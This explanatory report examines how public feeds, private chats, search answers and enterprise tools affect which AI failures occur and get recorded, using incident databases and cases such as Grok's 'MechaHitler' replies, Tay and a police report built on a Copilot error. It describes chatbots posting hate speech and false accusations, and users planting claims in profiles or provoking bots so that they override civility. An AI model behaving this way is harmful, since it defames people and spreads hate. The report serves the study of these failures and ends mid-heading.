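# How the deployment surface shapes AI failures and who notices them

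## What a deployment surface is

A deployment surface is the product setting in which people encounter an AI system's output. The term covers who sees the output, what records of it remain, and who can report or remove it. The term is useful because the same large language model (a program trained to continue text) can now appear in quite different settings. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts public replies on the social network X and also has one-on-one chats with people. OpenAI's ChatGPT is best known as a private chat app, but companies also buy it as a workplace tool.

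Four surfaces matter most. In a public feed, the system posts its replies on a social network, where others can see them. A private chat is a conversation that by default only the user and, within limits, the provider can read. A search answer is AI-written text on a search results page, such as the AI Overviews that Google shows above its ordinary links. An enterprise tool does work for an organisation and has access to its files, messages or software.

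Much of what the public knows about AI failures comes from news reports and catalogues built on them. These include a failure only if someone saw it and could show it to others, and the four surfaces differ greatly in how easy that is. A long list of scandals about one product may therefore mean that it fails often, or only that many people see its failures.

### One false sentence in four places

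In December 2025 a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google summary falsely stated that he had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences. MacIsaac learned of the summary when the First Nation confronted him with it, according to Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). Its readers were presumably people who had looked him up, and each would have seen it alone. If anyone saw it before the First Nation did, no one seems to have told him.

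Suppose the sentence had instead appeared as a reply on X. Everyone reading the thread would have seen it, probably including people who know the musician, and any of them could have shared a link or screenshot. Something similar happened in August 2026, when users got Grok to post a false accusation of a serious crime against Musk. Outlets including the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) covered it.

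In a private chat, the audience is one person. A concert organiser asks about a musician, reads the false sentence, and books someone else. The provider may hold a copy of the conversation but has no reason to open it. The musician never receives a cancellation that he could ask about. Although far fewer people have read the falsehood than on X, he is in a worse position to answer it.

The fourth place is a concert promotion company's document assistant. An employee asks it for a briefing on next season's performers, and the sentence goes into the briefing. Colleagues read the briefing as the company's own work, perhaps with no sign that a model wrote any of it. An administrator might be able to retrieve the original exchange, but only after someone starts to doubt the briefing.

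### Six properties of a surface

Researchers who compare AI products already use this term or a similar one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, use "deployment surface" for how a request reaches a model: through a voice app, a text app, or the API (application programming interface), which lets other software call the model directly. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses "modality" for a similar idea that includes system prompts, search, moderation and interface behaviour. Both usages concern what the system replies. A definition must also cover what happens to the reply afterwards if it is to explain how a failure is noticed.

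Six properties are enough to distinguish the four surfaces: who asks the question, who sees the output, who the output can harm, what enters the model's input besides the question, what records remain and who can access them, and who can withdraw the output.

The person who asks, the people who read the answer and the person it harms may all be different. In a private chat they are often the same person, while on X one person asks and a crowd reads. Someone using a search engine may not have wanted an AI answer at all. The person with the most to lose is often an affected third party, meaning someone harmed by an output they did not ask for. MacIsaac was one, as were two publishers that Google's AI Overviews falsely linked to scams. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports on the court ruling about those false links. Affected third parties usually have no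 account, history or feedback button connected with the output that harmed them.

The model's input nearly always includes more than the user's question. X tells its users that Grok can search public posts and the web before it answers, so strangers can supply part of the input. In the August 2026 case, users had planted the offending claims in their own profiles. A private chat may draw on files the user has uploaded and on earlier conversations, which the provider stores as "memory". A search answer depends on the web pages the search engine retrieves. Enterprise tools read internal documents, some of which the person asking may not be allowed to open.

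Records differ in who holds them and how long they last. A public reply is its own record, which anyone can read until someone removes it. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that ordinary chats stay in the user's account until the user or a workspace policy deletes them. OpenAI then normally deletes them permanently within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. Temporary chats stay out of the user's history, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. In a company, the employer decides how long to keep records. According to its listing in the app directory of Slack, the workplace messaging service, ChatGPT lets customers' administrators control how long data is kept, with a minimum of 90 days. Providers sometimes keep a copy of business traffic too. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced 30-day retention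 for all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic that arrives through other companies' products.

The person who prompted an output often cannot withdraw it. Roboin's *How to delete Grok conversation history* (2026) explains that someone who tags Grok on X can delete their own post but not Grok's reply. xAI can delete Grok's replies, and in July 2025 it began removing antisemitic ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Someone using a private chat can delete it, but this does not remove a passage already pasted into an email.

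| Property | Public feed | Private chat | Search answer | Enterprise tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Any account holder who tags the system | The user | Anyone who types a query, wanting an AI answer or not | An employee, or software acting for one |
| Who sees the output | Everyone who can see the thread | The user; the provider, within limits | Each searcher who receives that answer, separately | The employee, possibly administrators, and readers of any document that reuses it |
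| Whom it can harm | People named in the reply; readers of the thread | Chiefly the user; also people the user asks about | People and businesses named; searchers who act on it | The organisation, its clients, and people its decisions affect |
| What else enters the input | The thread, public posts and profiles, web pages | Earlier messages, memory, uploaded files, sometimes web pages | Retrieved web pages | Internal files, messages and software; sometimes web pages |
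| What records remain, and for whom | The post, for everyone; logs, for the platform and developer | Chat history, for the user; a copy, for the provider | Logs, for the search company; screenshots, for whoever took them | Workspace logs, for the employer; often a temporary copy, for the provider |
| Who can withdraw the output | The developer or platform | The user, for the stored chat only | The search company | The organisation, if it can find every document that reused the text |

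The columns describe typical settings, and many products fall between them. With a retailer's public customer-service bot, only the customer sees the reply, as in a private chat, but the retailer holds the log and supplies the background documents. Outsiders can test such a bot because anyone can talk to it, but an audit of Amazon's service chatbot, cited in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), ran into problems over whether its test conversations were a valid guide to real use. A private chat becomes a published page for anyone with the link once the user shares it.

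Assistants that post in company messaging channels are another mixture, in effect a feed with a restricted audience. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) describes how an assistant called Grok Bot exposed a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack in October 2026. The assistant was nominally an enterprise tool, but for the executive it behaved more like a public feed, because the audience that mattered was his own staff. Assessing a product on each of the six properties is more informative than arguing about which column it belongs in.

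### The layers between model and user

Strictly speaking, "the model" is the weights, a very large set of numbers that are fixed by training and turn input text into probabilities for what comes next. In everyday speech it means the whole product, which also includes several layers between the weights and the user. Each layer can differ from product to product.

The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. It may set a tone, supply recent facts or rule out topics. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps start every conversation with one, and that Anthropic's periodic updates to it do not apply to the API. Within the apps, chats with web search turned on use different instructions, which Anthropic does not publish. xAI also has separate prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X, according to SourcePulse's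 *grok-prompts*.

Filters are a separate layer, often with their own models. In *BELLS-O* (2026), a study of such systems, input filters detect harmful requests and output filters detect harmful responses. Filters may also redirect requests instead of blocking them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Anthropic sold the same weights to a restricted group of customers as Claude Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted. The arrangement continues in the current versions, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as one underlying model. A security question might thus get an answer from the new model in Mythos and from an older one in Fable. Anthropic's early figures show no such switch in more than 95% of Fable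 5 sessions, and in those sessions the two products performed effectively alike.

Everything else is product design: whether the system searches the web, what it remembers, whether it speaks or types, which accounts it can reach, and whether it publishes the result. These choices can cause serious failures even when nothing is wrong with the model's weights. Ancell traces the Slack leak to AI agents that shared one cloud computer, and where to run the agents is a design decision.

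Two products built on the same model can behave differently. A model with weights θ draws its reply y from a probability distribution p_θ(y | s, c, u), where s is the system prompt, c is any context the product adds (a thread, a memory, web pages, files) and u is the user's message. Filters then pass, block or replace y. If two products share θ and receive the same u but differ in s or c, their distributions generally differ too. Even when the distributions match, different filters can change what users see.

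Grok's antisemitic replies of July 2025 show the layers acting together. In a statement from the Grok account, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced (Willison (2025)), xAI blamed a few lines of instructions. One told the system to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response, and another asked it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI identified these lines through ablations, i.e. by removing parts and observing what changed. It said the lines led Grok to reinforce whatever was already in the thread, including hate speech. This is the company's own diagnosis, but it fits the mechanism well, since the instruction was in s and the hateful material was in c. In a private chat, the same instruction would have led Grok to reflect one user's tone back to that user, whereas on X Grok took up the tone of a hostile thread and published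 the result.

Tests that send the same messages to several products find large differences. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Lee et al., 2026), for instance, ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API. But companies often sell several sets of weights under one brand, and the paper notes that its app and API conditions used different model versions, so part of the difference may come from the weights.

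### Which failures occur, which are noticed, which are corrected

Public discussion of AI failures tends to conflate three questions: how often a failure occurs on a given surface, how often someone who could do something about it notices, and whether anyone then fixes it.

The second question concerns visibility, the chance that a failure becomes known to someone able to act on it. Visibility is separate from severity, since a trivial mistake in a public feed may be far more visible than a dangerous answer in a private chat. Suppose a public bot makes ten false accusations in a month, a private app makes a thousand, and nine from each come to light. A catalogue of known cases would show the same number for both products. Before a harm appears in a catalogue, it has to pass a series of filters, known as the detection funnel, and each surface lets through a different share of harms.

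A British police case shows how much the three answers can differ. On 24 October 2025, West Midlands Police gave a local safety advisory group a report on an upcoming match between Aston Villa and Maccabi Tel Aviv. The report cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, described the sequence of events in a letter to the Home Secretary (Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). Someone leaked the report to the media, and on 23 November The Sunday Times questioned its accuracy. The chief constable told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI to prepare it. Another interviewee told the inspectors that the invented match came from a search with Microsoft's Copilot. The chief constable later admitted this in a letter to MPs,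 as Computing reported in *West Midlands police admit AI error*. People noticed that the report was unreliable weeks before they noticed that an AI system had contributed to it.

According to Cooke's chronology, the advisory group decided on 16 October to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The report with the invented match came eight days later, for a meeting that was to consider the matter afresh, so the error supported an existing decision. The OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in that organisation's incident monitor, overstates the consequences by presenting the false information as having led to the ban.

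The correction was partial. The police force apologised and suspended its use of Copilot, and an official review followed. But according to Gizmodo, Microsoft said it could not reproduce the error, so it had no faulty output of its own to examine.

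## How a failure comes to be recorded, and why most do not

The West Midlands case is also in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers and editors compile mainly from news articles. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists it as number 1400. Without the inspectors' questions and the chief constable's correction, the invented football match would probably have been recorded as an ordinary police mistake.

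*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides the detection funnel into six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. It gives no figures for the individual filters, so any claim about how they affect a particular surface rests mostly on reasoning from that surface's design, supported by a few measurements.

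### From harm to report

A failure can be detected only if someone is able to recognize the harm. A crowd helps only if it includes someone who knows the truth, since a thousand strangers can read a false claim that someone was convicted of a crime without doubting it. A victim with an obvious loss is often better placed to notice the error, as Ashley MacIsaac was after he lost a concert. Gradual harms are hard to detect on every surface. Someone who comes to depend on a chat companion over a year cannot point to a day when something went wrong. Confidentiality matters less for detection, because a law firm's staff can spot a bad summary as well as anyone, but it does reduce the number of people who could notice a failure.

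Attribution means recognising that an AI system was involved. On X this is easy because the reply appears under Grok's name. In a workplace the text usually circulates under the name of an employee, who may prefer it that way. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that people may deliberately hide unsanctioned use of AI at work and in academia, so reports may be rare even if the practice is common. Attribution can also fail permanently when the people affected never interact with the system. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

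A failure passes the recording filter if a record of it exists and survives. Failures in public posts usually pass, since readers often take screenshots before the platform can delete anything. Searchers have no record of an answer unless they save it, and the next search may produce different text. Failures in private chats and workplace tools pass fairly often because chat histories and company logs preserve them. A confidentiality duty can even help, since firms that handle sensitive work often have to keep their files. But the people who hold these records would seldom publish them.

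For a failure to be disclosed, the record of it has to reach someone who will report it. This is hardly an obstacle on a public feed, because the product has already published the output. In a private chat, the user is usually the only person who could come forward, and doing so may mean revealing what they told the chatbot. Employees may be under contract to keep quiet. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of posts on X about AI systems that covertly pursue aims their users did not give them, discusses whose experiences are likely to be missing from such posts. Professional developers may be unable to share transcripts, less technical users may not realise that they have seen anything remarkable, and many people have no X account or no interest in posting.

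Companies could disclose failures that their users don't report, but they rarely disclose even incidents that are already public. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents from public databases to the involved companies' filings with the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%). Every incident in the sample was already known, so this figure doesn't measure how often companies reveal hidden failures. Securities filings are also meant for investors, and a single chatbot failure may be too small to matter to the finances of a company like Alphabet. The sample leaves out privately held developers such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

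A clear victim can sue a company that stays silent, and the lawsuit can put private records into a public file. Laws that require incident reports add less to the public record because most of those reports go only to authorities.

### How the databases are built

Whether a failure is recorded depends partly on how a database finds its material, and the two best-known databases do this very differently. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Most contributors read an article about an incident and send it in. Editors then check that it describes a discrete event and group reports of the same incident. By then, this process had produced 1,460 incident records.

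An even smaller group does most of this work. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined the AIID as of May 2024 and found that seven entries in its list of submitters, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70% of all incidents. Atherton alone accounted for 23%. The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times supplied the most reports. Because so few people submit most of the incidents, what they read affects what the database contains. In early 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news sources and fact-checking services for missed incidents and added deepfake advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria that dated from 2023 and 2024. A count of new entries in 2026 would therefore show a rise caused by a change in where one editor looked.

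The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses software instead. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm has occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and unrelated news. The system gathers articles for four days. Anything published later, such as a report of a lawsuit or inquiry months afterwards, is likely to become a separate event. About 1,000 AI events enter the system each day. The OECD gives the average number kept as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

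In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The newest entries included a warning about AI from the head of MI6 and Elon Musk's plans for self-driving Teslas, neither of which involved actual harm. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's records for actual harm, merged duplicates and excluded incidents already in the other databases. This left 6,129 incidents from 2016 to September 2026.

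Both methods favour public failures. A journalist can quote a bad post on X in full and link to it, whereas a failure inside a company usually gets press coverage only after a leak, a lawsuit or an official inquiry.

Finally, the report has to fall within the database's scope. The AIID accepts alleged harms and near misses, while the OECD separates harms from hazards. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) quotes the definition used by a third catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository (for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which describes an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event that becomes public". That definition excludes harms that stay inside a company and harms that build up slowly. A failure with an identifiable victim falls within scope more easily, because definitions are based on harm to someone or something.

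### Why a count cannot stand alone

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use a system, how often its use does harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the record. The funnel turns this into a formula:

R = E × h × (q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅ × q₆)

R is the expected number of recorded incidents. E is exposure, the number of times the harm could have happened, and h is harm per exposure. Each q is the probability that a harm passes one filter, given that it passed the earlier ones.

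Because the probabilities multiply, modest losses at each filter leave few harms in the database. If each of the six filters lets through half of the harms that reach it, one in 64 is recorded. A very low probability at one filter also keeps the total low, even if the other five are high. Suppose harms from a workplace tool have a 90% chance of passing each filter except disclosure, where the chance is 1%. About 0.6% of the harms are then recorded, and raising the other five probabilities to 100% would increase this only to 1%.

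We also cannot tell from a count alone which term in the formula has changed. If R doubles, people may be using the system twice as much, it may be doing harm twice as often, or journalists may have become twice as interested. Any combination of changes that multiplies to two fits equally well. We observe only R and have at least three unknowns, so at least two of them have to come from other sources, such as usage figures, surveys or the provider's own logs.

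Comparing one period with the next can help, since a filter that stays the same cancels out of the ratio. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more robust than absolute figures. But the filters often change. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) attributes to data collection rather than a real decline in incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some attract a growing share of attention while others fade or come and go. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, says that public interest in AI brings more reports to the AIID, but that individual failures become less newsworthy as the technology becomes routine. It suggests that the second effect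 is probably much larger.

Comparing surfaces is harder still. A public feed and a private chat differ in nearly every filter at the same moment, so nothing cancels.

The formula is a simplification because it assumes that each harm produces at most one record. The OECD monitor sometimes splits a single incident into several records, and both databases contain entries that summarise many cases.

### The size of the audience

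Part of the difference between surfaces is simply how many people see an output. If each of n viewers has the same probability p of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that each person who sees a falsehood has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. In a private chat, with one viewer, the chance of a report is 0.1%. With 44 viewers it is about 4.3%, and with 10,000 it is over 99.9%. The model and the falsehood are the same in each case, and only the number of viewers differs.

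A failure that harms one person can be as likely to be reported as one that hundreds of people only see. If each viewer has a 0.1% chance of reporting a failure, it takes 693 viewers to bring the chance of a report to one half. A single viewer who is personally harmed and has an even chance of complaining brings it to the same level.

Viewers do not decide independently whether to report a post, and this can greatly change the chance that anyone does. The followers of one account often share its views, so a smear that pleases them may go unreported however many of them read it. Suppose a post has a 50% chance of reaching a crowd in which nobody would report it, and a 50% chance of reaching one in which each member reports it with probability 0.2%. The average probability per viewer is still 0.1%, but with 10,000 viewers the chance of at least one report is now about 50%. People may also hold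 back because they assume that someone else has already complained. Sharing raises the chance of a report, because one person's objection brings in new viewers and increases n.

Search answers fit the formula poorly for a different reason. Ten thousand people may receive an answer to the same query, but each sees it alone and the wording may vary, so they cannot discuss it with each other as readers of a thread can. If one of them presses a feedback button, the complaint goes to the search company and the public does not see it. The formula gives the chance that someone receives a report, but that report still has to get through the rest of the funnel.

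### An estimate for conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate exposure from harm for a failure that happens mostly in private. They considered conversations in which US users sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked in how many the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

The calculation starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% of them were in the United States, and ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to about 60% over the period. Scaling up to all chatbots gives around 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

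To estimate the number of relevant conversations from the number of users, they used a figure from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. For 243 million users, that is about 365,000 people a week. Adding this up month by month gives roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

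Finally, Mengesha and colleagues use OpenAI's published test results for successive models to estimate the share of poor responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying this share by the earlier figures gives about 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| Quantity | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant US conversations (estimate) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
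| Conversations with a poor response (estimate) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a poor response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases among the OECD entries, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | × 3 |

Harm per exposure therefore changed by a factor of 1.7/3, or about 0.57, a fall of a little over 40%. (The table's 0.56 comes from the totals before rounding the factors.) The paper prints the fraction upside down, as 3/1.7 = 0.55, when 3/1.7 is about 1.76, but its figures still support its conclusion that harm per exposure fell. In a simulation that allows for uncertainty in the inputs, the paper gives a 58.6% weight to exposure rising while harm per exposure fell and 9.8% to both rising. It classes the rest as too close to call.

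The totals in the millions are less reliable than the trend. They apply a single OpenAI estimate from October 2025, 0.15%, to two whole years and to every other chatbot. OpenAI says such conversations are hard to detect and its figures may change materially. As of May 2026, Google had published no equivalent for Gemini, the second most used service. Companion apps popular with teenagers may attract different users from ChatGPT and give different replies. One person may also have several relevant conversations in a week, and a conversation that runs over several weeks may count more than once.

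The shares of poor responses are even less reliable. OpenAI warns that its test error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, because it selects test conversations likely to provoke bad answers. The failure rate in everyday use is probably much lower than the 60% found in those tests. If ordinary failures fell in step with test failures, there would still be a downward trend, but the size of the fall is uncertain. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o, whereas going from 60% to 8% would be a fall of 87%.

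Dividing the 12 AIID entries for 2025 by the estimated 4 million poor responses gives three per million, but this is not a detection rate, because most poor responses presumably led to no injury that anyone could report. The entries mostly record deaths, injuries or crises. Eight of the 14 across both years concern an individual's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The other six are safety tests and general reports, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Calculating a detection rate for deaths would require the number of deaths in which a chatbot played a part, which the estimate does not include.

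The comparison is still useful for showing the direction of each trend. Entries in the AIID rose sixfold while the estimated share of poor responses fell by more than 40%, so using the entries to measure how dangerous each conversation was would give the wrong trend.

### What the databases over-represent

Studies of the databases largely agree on the direction of their bias. Mengesha and colleagues expect sudden, dramatic harms to articulate English-speaking victims to be recorded most easily, and slow or diffuse harms to people in poorer or more remote places least easily. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large companies in the English-speaking world are overrepresented. In May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene, 47% of the incidents in the AIAAIC Repository were in the United States, partly because many AI companies and users are there. None of these studies checks a database against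 an independent count of harms, so the evidence is much better for the direction of the bias than for its size.

The effect on what researchers find is clearest in work on children. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Sexualisation, mostly through fabricated images, was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 and self-harm for 69. The paper warns against reading these counts as a ranking of what harms children most. A fake nude of a classmate is a discrete event with an identifiable victim and often circulates around a school, while a child's growing dependence on a chatbot happens in private and may never produce anything to report.

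Li and colleagues had the same problem with their 499 incidents, which they took from the AIID and AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, so they are unlikely to include gradual harms such as the loss of critical thinking. Sensational subjects that the public already understands, such as deepfake impersonations, may be over-reported. Malicious use was the most common cause of harm among the 499 incidents, accounting for 198. Hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, accounted for 56.

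Li and colleagues also found that most recorded harm fell on people who had not used the system. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds had found the opposite, a contrast they attribute to differences between generative and older AI. That may well be part of the explanation, since a deepfake is usually aimed at someone other than its maker. But the same pattern would appear if harms to users were common and mostly went unrecorded because they happened in private chats. Li and colleagues expect some slow harms, such as isolation and psychological addiction, to fall largely on users and to be missing from databases of this kind.

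## Public social feeds

Grok has replied publicly to users on X since March 2025. A user tags it under a post, and its answer usually appears in the thread within minutes. The best-known failures of such bots became public within hours, but most of Grok's replies have very few readers, so errors in them may go unnoticed.

Four features of a public feed shape how AI systems fail there. Strangers can provoke the system in front of an audience, and their thread becomes part of its input. When a provocation works, other people can see how to repeat it. The results can also harm people who have never used the system.

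### Provocation in front of an audience

On a public feed, a user can provoke a bot into posting something offensive from an official account, where the user's followers can enjoy it. Getting a private chatbot to produce an insult brings little reward by comparison. Failed attempts carry no penalty and attract no attention. With enough people trying, even a good filter will fail in public, since one that stops 99.9% of such attempts still lets through about ten in every 10,000.

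On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter (now X). Microsoft designed Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and some of them sent it racist and sexist slogans. Many of its worst tweets were copies, because Tay would repeat a user's words on request, but Tay generated others itself. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft suspended the account after about 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

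Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not explain the oversight, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the damage came from learning and how much from simple repetition. XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft bot in China, had by then held more than 40 million conversations, apparently without a major incident. This suggests that the audience mattered, but the bots also differed in language, country and users.

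A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test. The bot got stuck in a loop and tweeted several times a second that people were too fast and should take a rest. These tweets reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Nobody had set out to provoke this failure, but the feed made it as public as the earlier ones.

Most provocation seems to fail. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered the largest public collection of Grok's conversations on X, with 182,707 threads containing about 1.1 million tweets from March to early October 2025. They found that Grok usually responded to trolling with a joke and a change of subject. For instance, when a user asked whether AI could drink, Grok replied that it had no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

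A toxicity classifier flagged only 366 of Grok's replies in the collection, or 0.09%. Three annotators read all of them and found that Grok rarely produced toxic replies unprompted. Some followed a request to play a character. One user asked Grok to translate a message of sympathy about deadly rains in Nepal, with swear words and in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, and Grok did. The instruction to adopt a style in effect overrode the instruction to stay civil.

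For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept raising "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

xAI's explanation was that someone had changed the bot's system prompt on X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat, which quotes the statement at length, found it far from precise about who was responsible or what had happened technically. Whoever made the change had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised a team that would watch around the clock for bad answers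 that its automated systems had missed. It had already blamed an unapproved prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

### The thread becomes part of the input

When someone tags Grok on X, the model's input includes the surrounding posts, and Grok's reply then becomes part of the thread. If someone tags Grok again further down, the new input may include both that reply and any hostile posts in the thread. The thread can therefore drift in a direction that no single user chose.

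Chatbots on public feeds copy users' tone most easily. In one thread from the GrokSet data, a user asked Grok why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water, then swore at it. Grok gave a sensible explanation of how heat affects muscle proteins, in similarly foul language. Chatbots can also pick up users' claims. After a shooting in Toronto, someone asked Grok about the black market for guns in Ontario, and Grok based part of its answer on what other X users had been saying. The false accusation against Musk in August 2026 got into Grok's replies in a similar way.

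A copied claim may carry more weight in Grok's reply than it did in the original post. Migliarini and colleagues used software to sort the threads into 1,112 topics and found that political and social disputes dominated the ten largest. Users often treated Grok as a judge. When asked, for example, which of three Nigerian presidential candidates was the most competent and credible, it chose one.

In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies in which it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. The replies resulted from both imitating users' posts and following bad instructions. According to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July restored deprecated instructions. These said that Grok should match a post's tone and reply like a human, and that it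 was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison records xAI's explanation that trying to be engaging could lead Grok to express unethical opinions to please a user.

xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot on X at about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update. It later said that it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt. In an earlier response, which ForkLog reports, the company said that it was now blocking hate speech before Grok posted, and that X's millions of users helped it to find problems quickly. The monitoring team promised in May evidently did not prevent a longer failure less than two months later.

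xAI's account of the July failure may be incomplete. Daily Dot reports that once the story had spread, people also found strange replies from as early as 5 July, two days before the update. Another change may have contributed to these. According to Fortune (2025), the newest system prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. xAI also said that the failure had affected no other service using its Grok models, which outsiders could not easily check.

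The July replies also show the limits of public data. GrokSet covers that month, but the classifier flagged no identity attacks in it, so anyone who knew Grok only from this dataset might conclude that it had never attacked people for their ethnicity or religion. X and xAI may have deleted the worst replies before the researchers could collect them, and the researchers had roughly halved their sampling rate in July while they adjusted their software. The classifier may also have missed some replies. Migliarini and colleagues describe their toxicity rate as a conservative lower bound.

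### Imitation

When someone provokes an AI into a bad reply on a public feed, the prompt is normally visible just above the reply, so anyone who sees it can try the same wording or a variation. Screenshots spread both the prompt and the reply beyond the thread, and news coverage brings in more people. In July 2025, according to Daily Dot, Grok's replies to a probably fake account under the name Cindy Steinberg drew the first wave of attention. People then asked Grok to elaborate, got worse answers, and posted other examples, both new and old.

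A simple model shows how much imitation can matter. Suppose that each publicised failure leads on average to r further ones. One original failure then produces a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

failures, as long as r is below 1. If r is 0.5, the total is two. If r is 0.9, it is ten. At 1 or above, the expected number keeps growing until people lose interest or the operator intervenes. xAI gave increased abusive use as its reason for disabling the bot on 8 July, which suggests that imitation had become a large part of the problem.

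Imitation also makes counts of failures harder to interpret. The formula for recorded incidents puts exposure and harm before detection, but on a feed, detection can increase exposure because publicity leads more people to try the same thing. A hundred offensive replies in one afternoon may therefore come from a single weakness that users have just discovered, so the count is a poor measure of how often Grok gives offensive replies to people who are not seeking them.

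A publicised failure can become new input to a model even when nobody imitates it. In a 15 July statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said that Grok 4 had no surname, so when someone asked for it, the model searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt so that answers would not draw on the stated beliefs of past versions of Grok. Deleting the original posts would not have solved the problem, because the memes and news stories about them remained.

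### People outside the conversation

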